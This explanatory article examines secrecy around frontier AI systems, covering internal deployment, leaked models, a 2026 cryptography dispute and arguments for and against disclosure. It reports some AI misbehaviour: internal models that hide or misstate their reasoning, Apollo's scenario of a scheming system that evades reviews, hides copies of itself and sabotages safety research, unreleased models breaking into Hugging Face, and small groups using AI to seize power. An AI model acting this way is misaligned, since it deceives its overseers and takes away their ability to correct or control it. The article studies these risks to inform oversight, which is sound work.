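# Secrecy about the existence of capable AI systems, and its effects on oversight and conflict

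## What can be kept secret about an AI system, and from whom

Existence secrecy means concealing that an AI system of a given capability exists. Ordinary trade secrecy conceals only how a known product is made, as when a company sells a chatbot but guards its training methods. If the same company trains a far stronger model and uses it internally without telling anyone, outsiders do not know there is a model to ask about. Governments can hide AI systems in the same way. This matters for AI policy because legislators, regulators and foreign governments plan around their beliefs about how strong the strongest systems are, and secrecy can leave those beliefs months out of date.

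This section concerns frontier models, which are among the most capable AI models at a given time. A developer trains one by running a very large calculation over text, images and computer code, usually followed by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and receives rewards for passing tests. Engineers measure the calculation in operations and call it compute. Training produces a set of numbers called weights, and anyone who has them can run the model. A developer can train a model and start using it without announcing anything.

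### What a developer can hide

A developer can keep five things secret about an AI system: that it exists, what it can do, how it was made, its weights, and any incidents it has caused. Any one of these can become known without the others.

The public first heard of Claude Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic, through a leak. *Anthropic leak reveals new model Claude Mythos* (The Decoder, 2026) reports that the leaked draft documents described Mythos as the company's most powerful model to date and as "currently far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities". Readers of the drafts learned that the model existed and roughly what it was good at, but were no closer to running it or building one like it.

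A model's capabilities are harder to establish than its existence, partly because the developer may not know them well either. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, examined Anthropic's risk report of February 2026. Most of Anthropic's tests of how well a model works on its own had stopped being informative because the newest models scored near the top. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D"* (2026) notes that Anthropic therefore based its judgement mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff. Some of what outsiders do not know about a model's abilities is thus also unknown inside the company, so no disclosure rule can reveal it. The model's behaviour can add to the uncertainty. Researchers often read the step-by-step reasoning that a model writes before it answers, but insiders have told the news site Axios that the most advanced internal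 models sometimes leave out their real reasoning or write a misleading version of it.

A developer can keep secret how it made a system, including the model's design, the training data and the algorithms. A rival could use this knowledge to catch up, and a thief who had the weights could run the system without having to build one. For that reason, even people who want much more openness tend to treat weights separately. In *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (AI Futures Project, 2025), the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argued against secret training and wanted the public to know what the latest systems can do, but he also wanted to keep the weights away from terrorists. Much confusion about "openness" in AI comes from failing to distinguish disclosing what a system can do from releasing its weights.

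Incidents that can be kept secret include accidents, attacks and lapses in safeguards. Anthropic uses filters that are meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. In August 2026 the company published a risk report describing a gap in this protection that lasted about eleven months, from May 2025 to April 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) described the gap as the most serious matter in the report. The models' existence was publicly known during that time, but outsiders judging the company's safeguards had a mistaken view of them that was not corrected until four months after the gap closed.

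### The audiences

An AI system can also be secret from some groups but not others. The public is the largest of these groups. Legislators and regulators need to know about a system to make or enforce rules for it. Rival firms want to know how far behind they are, and foreign states want to know the same for military reasons. The developer's own board and staff may also know less than one would expect. Kokotajlo predicted that only a few teams in a closed-off part of the company, together with its leadership and security staff, would know what the latest systems could do. Directors and engineers outside that circle would then know little more than the public.

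The most capable internal models of early 2026 show how a system can be secret from one audience and known to another. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to theirs between March and June of that year, along with unpublished information such as how the companies used them. The evaluators could test these models while the general public could not use them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wrote that the company had since begun working with "embedded evaluators", outsiders whose access, much like an employee's, puts them somewhere between the staff and the public.

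Because of espionage, foreign adversaries can learn a secret before people at home do. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb, hid its work from Congress but failed to hide it from the Soviet Union. Kokotajlo expects the Chinese government to find out about advanced AI projects whether or not the American public does. If that is right, secrecy that is justified by a foreign rival may mainly keep information from people at home.

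Public disclosure means telling everyone that a system exists and what it can do, while confidential notification means telling a government body the same thing without publishing it. In both cases, the audience at first has only the developer's word. Verification means checking, by inspection or measurement, that the declaration is true and complete. Completeness is harder to check because inspectors must find any models the company has not declared before they can test them.

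### Internal deployment

Internal deployment is a developer's use of a model for its own work, whether or not the model is released. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer from the safety organisation Apollo Research, is based on the expectation that the most advanced future systems will first be used inside the companies that build them. An earlier example is GPT-4, a model used in the chatbot ChatGPT, which OpenAI kept internal for about six months before releasing it in 2023.

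Some of the delay is due to caution and some to logistics. A developer needs time to test a model and build filters against misuse. The model may also cost too much to run for millions of customers. In leaked drafts, Anthropic described Mythos as very expensive to serve and said it wanted to make the model much more efficient before any general release. In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) adds that developers must design interfaces, arrange secure hosting with cloud companies, clear legal questions and train the model for tasks that customers want but researchers don't, such as making slides. The developer's own staff can still use the model in the meantime.

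The stronger motive is to use the model for AI research. A model that writes good code can build and run the experiments that lead to the next model, and can produce training data for it. A better successor then does the same work faster. People in the field call the fully automated form of this loop recursive self-improvement. For a company in a close race, a few months of exclusive use may be worth more than a few months of sales, because the gain carries over into every later model while customers and competitors still have the older one. Patel expects this motive to grow stronger as the loop speeds up, since preparing a release takes staff time away from research.

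The safety checks that companies first set up are poorly suited to internal use. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) pointed out that many developers' policies centred on testing a model before its public release. Regulators treat cars and children's toys the same way, but the main danger from those products is to the buyer. An AI model can do harm before it is released if it is already writing code inside the company or if a thief copies it from the company's servers.

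A company can withhold a model from the public without hiding that it exists, as Anthropic did twice in 2026. In April, Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reported that the company would give a preview version of Mythos to just over 40 organisations but not to the public. Anthropic said it made this decision because the model was skilled at finding security flaws, and that the security industry needed to hear about such capabilities because other companies would have them within six to 18 months. In August, Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that the company had disclosed an internal model that appeared to be stronger than Mythos. Anthropic said that its staff used the model heavily for coding and generating data, and that it had no plans to release it. In September, OpenAI announced a broad release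 of its model Astra but at first limited the most powerful hacking-related abilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

In all three cases outsiders could not use the model, or the strongest part of it, but they could argue about it, ask regulators to look at it and prepare for others like it. Existence secrecy prevents them from doing those things too. Restricted access and existence secrecy can overlap, though. Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains many exploratory versions that it does not intend to release, and Model 2 was one of these. A company could disclose one such model and leave outsiders guessing about the rest.

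### How far internal models run ahead

Nobody outside the companies has measured the gap between internal and public models, and the available figures are informed guesses. Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, estimated in April 2025 that a frontier capability typically existed for three to nine months before it was announced to the public. He expected leaders to extend this period once their systems could do most of the research. A later Redwood Research post, *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, estimates separately how far insiders are ahead in their knowledge of safety research, model capabilities and algorithms, using "two months of information" as a yardstick. The author says the estimate is close to the median view of the company staff they asked, but wishes someone would do a proper survey.

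These numbers measure slightly different things. Kokotajlo's runs from a model's existence to its announcement, while the Redwood author's concerns what insiders know. A third gap separates announcement from release. Anthropic announced the Mythos preview on 7 April 2026 and nine weeks later, on 9 June, opened a model of the same class to everyone under the name Fable 5, with protections that blocked some risky requests (Axios, *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers*, 2026). Staff had the model for some time before April, so the lag from first use to public use was longer than nine weeks.

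A lag in months also means little unless the speed of progress is known, a point that both Patel and the Redwood author make. Work on the Riemann hypothesis shows how much can change in a few months. The hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about where a certain function equals zero, was among the most famous unsolved problems in mathematics. On 10 August 2026, Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reported that an unreleased research version of its model Claude had failed to prove the hypothesis but had raised the proportion of zeros known to obey it from at least 41.6% to at least 67.2%. Anthropic did not expect the same techniques to lead to a full proof. On 20 November, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a full proof, 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. A day later, the maintainers of Lean and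 its library Mathlib certified the proof as correct in their communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Someone whose information was three months old at that point would have known only of the partial result.

Alpöge works at Anthropic and used an unreleased research version of Claude. Madison Mills reported this in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Axios, 24 November 2026), along with a wider claim from more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than anything they have released, and have struggled to make them safe enough for the public. Some insiders now want to deploy future frontier models only internally, perhaps with outside access through products for particular fields such as science. Others question whether to train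 new models at all. Anthropic's spokesperson said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," and OpenAI responded that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow releases.

The sources are anonymous, and "far more powerful" is not a measurement. In August Anthropic had described Model 2 as a noticeable improvement, but smaller than the jump Mythos had brought earlier in the year. The stronger language in November could reflect models trained since then. The proof independently supports the claim, at least for mathematics, because anyone can check it without trusting the company or having access to the model. Such results establish a minimum for what a hidden system can do, but outsiders cannot learn from them how many attempts the model needed, how much compute it used, or what it can do in fields where success produces no publishable proof. Damage can also reveal a hidden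 system, as when unreleased models were responsible for a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

### Three terms from the study of conflict

Three terms from older theories about why wars start recur in the debate about keeping AI secret from rival states.

Private information is something one side knows about its own strength and the other does not. A government with a hidden AI system has private information, and a rival that underestimates that government may refuse a settlement it would have accepted had it known about the system.

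A commitment problem occurs when a deal fails because one side cannot credibly promise to keep the deal after growing stronger. Openness alone does not solve this problem, since a rival may know exactly what a system can do today and still fear what its owner will demand with a better one next year.

A preventive attack is meant to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. A government that learned of a nearly finished AI system abroad might strike the data centres for this reason, even if the system's owner had threatened nobody.

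## The case for keeping a capable system secret

Defenders of secrecy worry that announcing a capable system might show rivals where to direct their research and attackers where to break in. They also worry that the public or the government might overreact, and that a developer planning to use its lead for safety work might lose that lead.

### Kinds of openness

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished several things a developer can be open about, including its science, source code, safety techniques, its systems' capabilities and its goals. A developer can publish its safety techniques while keeping its code secret. Hiding a system's existence mainly means withholding information about capabilities, so an argument against publishing source code doesn't automatically support hiding the system.

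Bostrom thought almost any increase in openness was desirable in the short run, because sharing code and science lets more people use existing techniques at little cost. He was less sure of the effect over a somewhat longer period. A rule that forced companies to share their work might weaken their incentive to invest in research, but it would also keep them from duplicating one another's efforts.

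Bostrom used "the long run" to mean the arrival of AI at or above human level, whenever that came. Sharing science and code would then leave developers more evenly matched, and none could easily slow down. He considered openness about safety techniques clearly good as long as it did not give away too much else. He also welcomed openness about goals, since developers who expect to benefit from a rival's success have less reason to rush. He was divided about openness on capabilities. It would help societies prepare, but in a simple race model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, it makes the race more dangerous even if it reveals nothing about design.

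A developer could therefore be open at first and secretive later. Bostrom saw a drawback in this, because openness a developer can reverse is not a credible promise to share the benefits of advanced AI. Companies now use their models to do AI research, so the late stage he had in mind may already have begun.

### Knowing that something is possible

Researchers spend much of their time on approaches that turn out not to work. When a company announces a breakthrough, its rivals learn that at least one approach works, and they can move staff and compute to the problem. Many defenders of secrecy think this knowledge is most of what a rival needs, because good engineers can work out the rest.

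How much it helps depends on how many ideas the rival still lacks. Bostrom used a small model, for a different purpose, that makes this easier to see. Suppose a system requires *k* key ideas, and each researcher finds any given idea at a rate of *r* per year. A group of *n* researchers working for *y* years then finds all the ideas with probability

(1 − e^(−*rny*))^*k*.

With *r* = 0.01 and one year of work, a rival that lacks one idea has an 18% chance of success with a team of 20 people, and a 63% chance if an announcement persuades it to expand the team to 100. If it lacks three ideas, the chance rises from 0.6% to 25%. These inputs are only illustrative, and Bostrom called the model too simple to be realistic. Still, an announcement can help a rival a great deal without revealing any method, and a developer that has found several difficult tricks keeps some protection after announcing.

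All this assumes that the rival did not already believe the result was possible. If every large developer expects a bigger training run to produce a stronger model, news that one has done so will change few plans. The argument applies better to surprises, such as a much cheaper training method or success in a field that others had given up on. A company also gives away less if it describes a new ability in general terms without naming the technique behind it.

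States also have reason to hide what is possible because some abilities stop being useful once the target knows about them. If a government can read a rival's encrypted messages and the rival finds out, it will change its encryption. For a government with an AI code-breaker, the most valuable part of the secret may be that the ability exists.

### Thieves, spies and saboteurs

Attackers also learn from an announcement which servers are worth breaking into. Thieves may want the weights, spies may want the training methods, and saboteurs may want to corrupt the system or damage the data centre.

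The journalist Jim VandeHei (2026) reported in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that some American intelligence officials feared China could steal AI companies' unpublished work on breaking encryption. He also noted that the companies handle their own security. Officials who distrust that security have a reason to want fewer people to know the work exists.

Keeping a system secret protects an obscure laboratory better than a famous one. A foreign intelligence service has good reason to target Anthropic or OpenAI whether or not either has announced anything recently. If Kokotajlo is right that the Chinese government will learn about advanced projects anyway, secrecy does little against the most capable attackers, although it may keep away criminals with less patience and money. A government can hide a project better than a company can by placing it in a facility that nobody associates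 with AI.

### Panic, investment and shutdown

Some of the feared reactions come from people who cannot judge the news for themselves. On 2 December 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA) and technology companies announced that some important encryption was weaker than people had believed. The price of bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, fell sharply, according to a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work* (2026).

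Rumours can cause alarm as well. In November, Anthropic privately showed several cryptographers its results on lattice problems, the mathematics behind some of the newest encryption. Mallory Knodel's *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* (2026) describes how *Nature* then ran a story speculating about a devastating breakthrough, and a new website appeared for a group of respected cryptographers who promised a statement. The group was meant to give calm advice, but people took its existence as a sign of catastrophe. When Anthropic published its results on 30 November, the group found no practical break in the standards in use.

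Knodel concluded that responsible communication sometimes means waiting. Her example supports a short delay while experts prepare an assessment. It gives weaker support for a long silence, because the alarm spread while outsiders knew something was coming but did not know what.

Another reason for secrecy is that news of a breakthrough can draw money and talent into a race, even if nobody learns how the leader did it. A government also has to consider that a foreign government may respond with its own crash programme.

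The third fear is that someone will stop the project. Bostrom expected openness about capabilities to make nationalisation more likely, since a government could see exactly when and where to step in. Some developers might therefore tell only audiences they consider constructive. He gave the example of technocrats who think that a useful technology, genetically modified crops, would have met fewer obstacles in Europe if scientific and political elites had dominated the debate. He also gave the opposing view, that AI is too important to leave to programmers, executives and government insiders, who may have narrow interests.

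Anyone who hides a system to prevent a shutdown assumes that the shutdown would be a mistake. A developer whose system should be shut down can make the same argument, and outsiders cannot tell the two cases apart until they know about the system.

### Time for safety work

Bostrom's main worry about openness was that it could take away a leading developer's option to pause. Some safety measures may depend on the details of the finished system and so can't be completed beforehand. He imagined a developer that has a working system but needs another six months to design, build and test a way of controlling it. With a year's lead, the developer could take those six months and still be ahead, but with only a month's lead it would lose first place, perhaps to someone less careful. The more competitors there are, the more likely it is that at least one will go ahead without adequate safeguards.

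A lead also lets a developer use a safer system that performs worse. Bostrom's example was a safe AI that runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. A developer in a close race could not use the safe AI without falling behind, but one far ahead could use it while looking for a better solution. A government with such a lead might use the time to negotiate limits with other states, although it would eventually have to reveal some of its strength for them to take its offer seriously.

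Sharing code and methods shortens a developer's lead directly. Announcing that a system exists shortens it only if the news helps or motivates rivals, so this argument supports hiding a system's existence less strongly than it supports keeping technical details private. The argument also requires the developer to know that it is ahead, which is harder if competitors are hiding systems too, and to spend the extra time on safety. If nobody outside the company knows about the system, only the company's staff and directors can make sure it does this.

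Even a sincere developer may do safety work badly. Bostrom thought people could more easily fool themselves about a system's safety than about its capabilities, because tests of capability give more objective feedback. Outside researchers might correct this bias, and he favoured letting them contribute to safety work where a project could do so without disclosing too much.

### Motives that serve the developer

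Secrecy can also benefit the developer at other people's expense. Exclusive use of a strong model speeds up a company's research. Bostrom, citing the economist Jack Hirshleifer, noted that whoever first knows a technology has become feasible can also profit by trading on that knowledge before the market reacts. Someone who knew in November 2026 what the NSA would announce in December could have bet against bitcoin.

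Secrecy also postpones regulation, because legislators cannot write rules for a system they have never heard of. It may reduce legal liability too, since a published warning that a model can do something dangerous would help a later plaintiff show that the company knew of the danger.

Some commercial motives favour disclosure. Axios reported that in September 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to go public, and had to convince investors that their businesses were growing while assuring governments that their models were not unacceptably risky. A company in that position has reasons to advertise its models' strengths and say less about their dangers. Researchers also like to publish, so a secretive company may find it harder to hire the best ones.

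Self-serving and public-spirited motives for secrecy are hard to tell apart, even for the people who have them. Bostrom warned that most groups will probably think of themselves as exceptionally altruistic and safety-minded, whether or not they are, and can then use that belief to justify staying closed. Whom a developer hides the system from is a better clue to its motives. Fear of theft or imitation is a good reason not to publish, but a weaker reason to withhold the facts from an official with a security clearance. A company trying to avoid regulation would want to keep the facts from that official above all. But a developer may also hide a system from officials because it sincerely fears that the government would seize or misuse it.

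### The cryptography dispute of December 2026

In 2026, American officials and AI companies faced many of these choices over mathematical discoveries. Encryption protects messages and bank transfers by relying on problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. VandeHei reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the government they were making much faster progress than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. They had not broken it, but believed they plausibly could with enough compute. The discussions began in the summer and stayed secret for months.

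On 3 December the *New York Times* reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. The agency wanted them to confine any further work to a small team that coordinated closely with it, according to Hamza Faisal's *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (2026). Anonymous sources told Reuters that Anthropic's work had been on hold since October and that Google's had nearly stopped in November. They said the NSA was also considering requiring security clearances for people doing sensitive work, limiting commercial AI users' ability to find weaknesses in cryptographic algorithms, and requiring that it see any significant finding first.

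A first look would let the NSA warn people whose systems needed repair and also exploit a weakness abroad before anyone repaired it. In this case, the agency issued its public warning sooner than even the companies had anticipated, VandeHei reported.

In a joint statement on 5 December (Anthropic, 2026), OpenAI and Anthropic said that while testing unreleased models, researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said they had promptly told the government, that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public, and that they did not affect the new "post-quantum" standards, which are meant to withstand quantum computers. The companies restricted access to the findings, withheld their methods and exact discovery timelines, and did not mention a pause.

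Anthropic withheld the details of its December findings, which concerned encryption that people still relied on. It had been more open in July, when *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described attacks on HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and on a reduced version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected systems in use.

Even the December statement gave rivals some help, because they learned from it that AI models can find such weaknesses and that the older encryption was worth examining. The companies could hardly have told people what to replace without disclosing this. They did not explain why they kept the dates secret, but a rival who knew the dates might work out which generation of models had been strong enough.

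A day earlier, in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less*, the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser (2026) had supported careful disclosure, especially when people need time to repair their systems, but opposed slowing the research itself. She argued that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay "within national borders or a handful of AI laboratories". People trust a cipher because experts have tried to break it and failed, so less research would also give them less reason to trust it. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, an interest disclosed in the article.

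OpenAI and Anthropic cited Goldwasser's argument in their statement, even though Reuters' sources said both had paused such work. But OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a podcast that the government was right to decide "who sees what when". The disagreement is largely about how soon others would make the same discoveries. Two companies found weaknesses separately, which suggests it could be soon, although they did not say whether they had found the same ones. If others would find them soon, a pause would gain little, but delaying publication of the methods by a few months could still be useful. Both companies plan to move their systems to the new encryption by mid-2027.

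The dispute was about findings made by models, and the public already knew that both companies had unreleased models. Goldwasser's point about containment applies less to the models themselves. A mathematician anywhere might rediscover a proof, but a rival needs a great deal of compute to train a frontier model, so a lead in models could last longer. Secrecy about a weakness in encryption also has a natural end, because the details become much less dangerous once people replace the faulty encryption. A hidden model has no equivalent repair, and its developer can always find a reason to wait longer.

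Withholding a finding can conceal how capable a model is, and the government also appears to keep secrets about models. VandeHei reported that the NSA examines unreleased models more closely than the public knows and sometimes delays them, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. He compared the arrangement to "a secret regulatory regime" and could not fully determine why officials keep it hidden.

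## The case for disclosing it, to the public or to officials

Critics agree that a developer should not keep a highly capable system secret, but they disagree about whom it should tell. Kokotajlo wants the public to know what the most advanced systems can do. Others, including Apollo Research, would have developers tell selected officials and give the public only an outline of the safeguards. Both camps fear that developers will lose control of a system, or that whoever controls it will gain too much power. They disagree about how many people need to check a developer's work and how much rivals would gain from seeing it.

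### Kokotajlo's argument against secret training

In an April 2025 essay for the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system at least as good as the best human experts at every cognitive task. He thinks there is a good chance that a company will train one before 2030. He expects the company's leaders to hide it for some months while using it to build stronger systems, because they will fear a public backlash, faster competitors or an order to stop.

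He also expects them to tell the President, even if their intentions are bad. If they didn't tell the White House, an employee might expose the project and the government might shut it down. A President who already knew, and believed that secrecy kept the technology from China, would be more likely to see that employee as a traitor. The White House could also help the company prevent or discredit leaks. Telling a few officials could therefore protect a project from oversight.

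A few dozen people would then have to work out whether the system is aligned, meaning that it pursues the goals its developers intended. A smaller group of executives and officials would read their reports and decide what to do. Kokotajlo says they would face questions such as whether the system should lie for the greater good, and whose side it should take if the government and the company disagree. They might also have to choose between a powerful system and a weaker, more expensive one whose thoughts they could monitor.

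These people would be biased because they would want to believe the methods they had approved were sound. They would also lack expertise. The President could not evaluate a technical argument about safety, and the White House would hesitate to consult many outside specialists because each one might leak.

Such a group could easily approve a misaligned system. Kokotajlo separates failures that a system tries to conceal from those it does not. Developers have a chance to notice and fix the unconcealed ones, but a single concealed failure could be catastrophic if the system has broad access and is more capable than its overseers. He expects at least a few concealed failures in a hurried and largely automated project. He compares the problem to rocketry, where SpaceX's engineers have lost rockets in test launches despite well-understood physics and detailed simulations. AI developers have no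 comparable laws for predicting what goals training will produce.

Kokotajlo argues that secrecy would be dangerous even if the system turned out to be aligned, because it would do what the small group controlling it wanted, and the group could use it to take over the government. He also worries about lesser temptations. Leaders who had made reckless decisions might fear a trial if they gave up power, and might ask the system how to avoid one.

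Kokotajlo's argument for disclosure depends on his forecast that very few people will know about AGI, and events so far have only partly matched it. METR's evaluators examined four companies' internal models in 2026, and Anthropic disclosed Model 2, but insiders later described much more powerful unreleased models. A company would have stronger reasons to keep AGI secret than it has with these models.

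### Why he changed his mind about openness

Kokotajlo used to think, much as Bostrom did, that openness would intensify the race. He thought the winner might then be a developer who cut corners on safety or used its system to seize power, so he wanted responsible people to build AGI first.

Kokotajlo now thinks that rivals will race about as hard as they can whether or not the leader announces its progress. He argues that a serious slowdown would require countries to agree on one, and that the Chinese government would learn of the project anyway, as Stalin learned of the atomic bomb. He also no longer sees openness as a single scale from total secrecy to published weights and code, since a company can let outsiders study a system while keeping its weights secret. He thinks he underestimated the danger of concentrated power, and now expects the situation to be chaotic enough to tempt even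 well-meaning leaders to abuse their position.

The claim that rivals are already racing at full speed is the most disputable of these, because an announcement can still bring a rival new money or a better research direction. Kokotajlo says he is not confident in his conclusions and is even less confident in any particular set of policies.

### What developers would publish

Kokotajlo would begin by asking chief executives to state publicly that training AGI in secret would be unsafe and unethical, and to promise not to do it. They could say this even if they doubted that anyone could keep such a project secret. Company commitments and government rules would then make the promise difficult to break unnoticed:

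- Once a company's models reached agreed scores on certain tests, it would publish its best internal results on every capability of interest.
- At least 10,000 outside researchers would get monitored access to every model still in use inside the company, so that they could look for flaws and study alignment.
- The company would publish a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system will not cause a catastrophe, and would keep it up to date and invite public comment.
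- Employees could criticise the safety case in public without first showing their comments to the company.

Kokotajlo estimates that these measures would bring 10 to 1,000 times more brainpower to the problem. The figure is plausible as a head count, since ten thousand researchers would outnumber a few dozen insiders by several hundred to one. However, many of the outsiders would work on the problem part-time and know less about the system. He concedes that the same small group would still make the decisions. But more people would debate them, and a group planning to seize power would find it harder to act unnoticed.

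Six months earlier, Kokotajlo and the policy analyst Dean Ball had made a more modest proposal in the Foundation for American Innovation's *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024). They disagreed about SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the governor had just vetoed, but agreed that the public cannot sensibly decide whether to regulate systems it knows nothing about. Legislators who lacked the facts might pass harmful laws or fail to act when they should.

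Under one measure Ball and Kokotajlo propose, the public would learn when a developer first observed a major new capability, as defined in the developer's own safety plan. The developer would not have to explain how it achieved the result. The AI Safety Institute, a government body, could make the announcement without naming the company. Withholding the name would make it only slightly harder for thieves to choose a target, since they name only four companies doing the most advanced research. A developer could also delay the announcement by defining the capabilities loosely in its plan.

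They also wanted developers to publish the goals and principles they train their models to follow, so that users could tell intended behaviour from mistakes. Developers would publish their safety cases too, with sensitive details removed, but would not need a regulator's approval for them. Whistleblower protections modelled on those in SB 1047 would cover employees who reported lawbreaking or extreme risks. Companies could adopt all four measures voluntarily, or governments could require them.

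Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argued in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that laws on frontier AI should apply to large developers, not to particular models or uses. Such a law could more easily cover a hidden model, because the developer's duties could begin before the model's release.

### The two threats in Apollo's report

Apollo Research published *AI Behind Closed Doors* in the same month as Kokotajlo's essay. The report raises his two main concerns but recommends telling far fewer people.

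The report first considers how a company could lose control of a system that does AI research. Suppose better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given result by a factor of three each year, and an AI researcher raises this factor to nine. The total improvement after *t* years is then 9^*t*, which reaches 3 when *t* = ½, so the company makes a year's worth of progress at the original rate in six months. The report calls this a tripling of the rate of progress, but it is a doubling, because 9 is 3 squared. Tripling the rate would mean a factor of 27 each year, and the same progress would take four months. The numbers are hypothetical, but they illustrate how staff could have much less time to check each model before the next one replaced it.

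The danger grows if the system is scheming, which the report defines as "covertly and strategically pursuing misaligned goals". In its example, a developer instructs a system to improve AI research. The system cuts training costs to a third, and the developer rewards it with more resources and freedom. Ethics and legal reviews then slow the work, and each time the system gets around one, its success reinforces that behaviour. The system might later hide copies of itself or sabotage safety research, and could pass its faults to the models it helps train.

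When the report appeared, researchers had seen only clumsy forms of scheming in controlled tests, so the example describes a possibility without estimating how likely it is. Since the break-in at Hugging Face, it has become easier to accept the broader point that a model can cause harm before its release.

The other threat described in the report is that a company, or a few people inside it, could gain enormous power without outsiders noticing. If progress came mainly from better software, the company would not need to build new data centres that might alert people. Coup plotters have traditionally needed many helpers, any of whom might refuse or talk. A small group with exclusive access to a very capable system could use it to do much of the helpers' work. Power could also shift without a plot if a government came to depend on one company's systems for its most important operations.

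### Rules for other hazardous products

American law already regulates several dangerous products before anyone sells them, and Apollo uses these rules as models for AI. A laboratory must register with the federal health department before possessing Ebola virus or certain other agents. It must also submit plans for security, biosafety and emergencies, and the Attorney General assesses whether the laboratory poses a security risk.

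A manufacturer that makes small quantities of a new chemical for research must evaluate the known health risks and warn anyone who may come into contact with it. Before trying the chemical out on a limited number of customers, the company must persuade the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) that the trial poses no unreasonable risk, and state the maximum number of people it will expose. The maker of a new pesticide needs an EPA permit before testing it, and must provide the results of any appropriate earlier toxicity tests.

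These examples are good evidence that a duty to tell officials can begin before a product reaches the market, but they help less in deciding what should trigger that duty for AI. A laboratory knows when it has Ebola virus in its freezer, but a developer may not know what a model can do until it has tested the model thoroughly, and by then staff may already be using it.

Apollo recommends that companies test models for dangerous capabilities and scheming before internal use begins. Certain results would trigger restrictions the company had chosen in advance. One team would run the tests, and a separate board would decide whether the company could use the model, who would have access and for what purposes. The board could include independent experts, or government officials once models became capable enough to threaten national security.

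Staff with access and selected government agencies would receive a system card, a document describing the model's abilities and the safety work done on it. In high-stakes cases, the agencies could veto some of the company's decisions. Companies and governments would also prepare joint emergency plans, and protected channels for whistleblowers would help reveal problems the tests had missed.

Under the report's proposal, the public would hear about the safety rules and the board but get little or no information about the model itself, mainly to avoid "undue race dynamics". The report addresses its recommendations to companies and suggests that governments could reward cooperation with better security, reliable energy or faster permits, but a company that wanted to hide a model for bad reasons could turn down the offer.

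### Notification as protection against theft

Delaney and Acharya (2025), in *The Hidden AI Frontier*, want the US government to require companies to share information about their best internal models with officials. Fear of theft is a common reason for secrecy, but they treat it as a reason to tell officials, because a government knows more than any company about defending against foreign spies and can't help protect a model it doesn't know exists.

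By their account, the cost of training a leading model was approaching $1 billion in 2025, which made stealing one attractive. A thief who wanted to reach the frontier would need the newest internal model, since a released one would already be months old. RAND, an American research organisation, has proposed five levels of security for AI developers, ranging from level 1, which stops amateur hackers, to level 5, which withstands the most skilled attackers in the world. Google's documentation for its Gemini 2.5 model mentioned alignment with level 2. In July 2025 a US government employee accidentally leaked access to at least 52 internal models belonging to the company xAI.

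Delaney and Acharya doubt that competition will fix weak security at AI companies. Strict security is expensive and slows research, so a company that adopts it may fall behind less careful competitors. Each company also has a reason to wait for others to repair the software they all use, because it benefits from those repairs too. A company that takes security seriously only after a theft will need a long time to improve it.

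An essay in AI Frontiers proposes that each company tell the government about its most capable internal models, how its staff use them and how it protects them. Officials would test models earlier and share what they know about attackers. The months before release could also serve as an "adaptation buffer", in which cybersecurity firms use a new model to find and repair weaknesses before criminals have anything similar. Anthropic's limited preview of Mythos came close to this. The buffer only works if a company tells more people about the model than just a few officials.

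By mid-2026, supporters of the Trump administration were making a similar case. *Under the Radar*, a paper from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, estimated that in early 2026 undisclosed models were about two months ahead of public ones. It objected that thousands of employees, many of them foreign nationals, could use advanced hacking abilities that the government did not know existed, and that the government's voluntary review of new models applied mainly to those a company planned to release.

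The institute proposed that the government extend its voluntary review to internal models, require companies to give agencies access to them, or collect reports, perhaps monthly, on test scores, security weaknesses and the computing power devoted to internal use. Each option would apply to any system that matched or beat the company's previous best on classified government tests, whatever its stage of development. This trigger is stricter than Ball and Kokotajlo's because a company could not avoid it by writing a vague safety plan or calling the model unfinished. It could also cover Safe Superintelligence, a company that has never released a model. According to the institute, the government knows nothing about that company.

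### Whether public disclosure helps rivals at home

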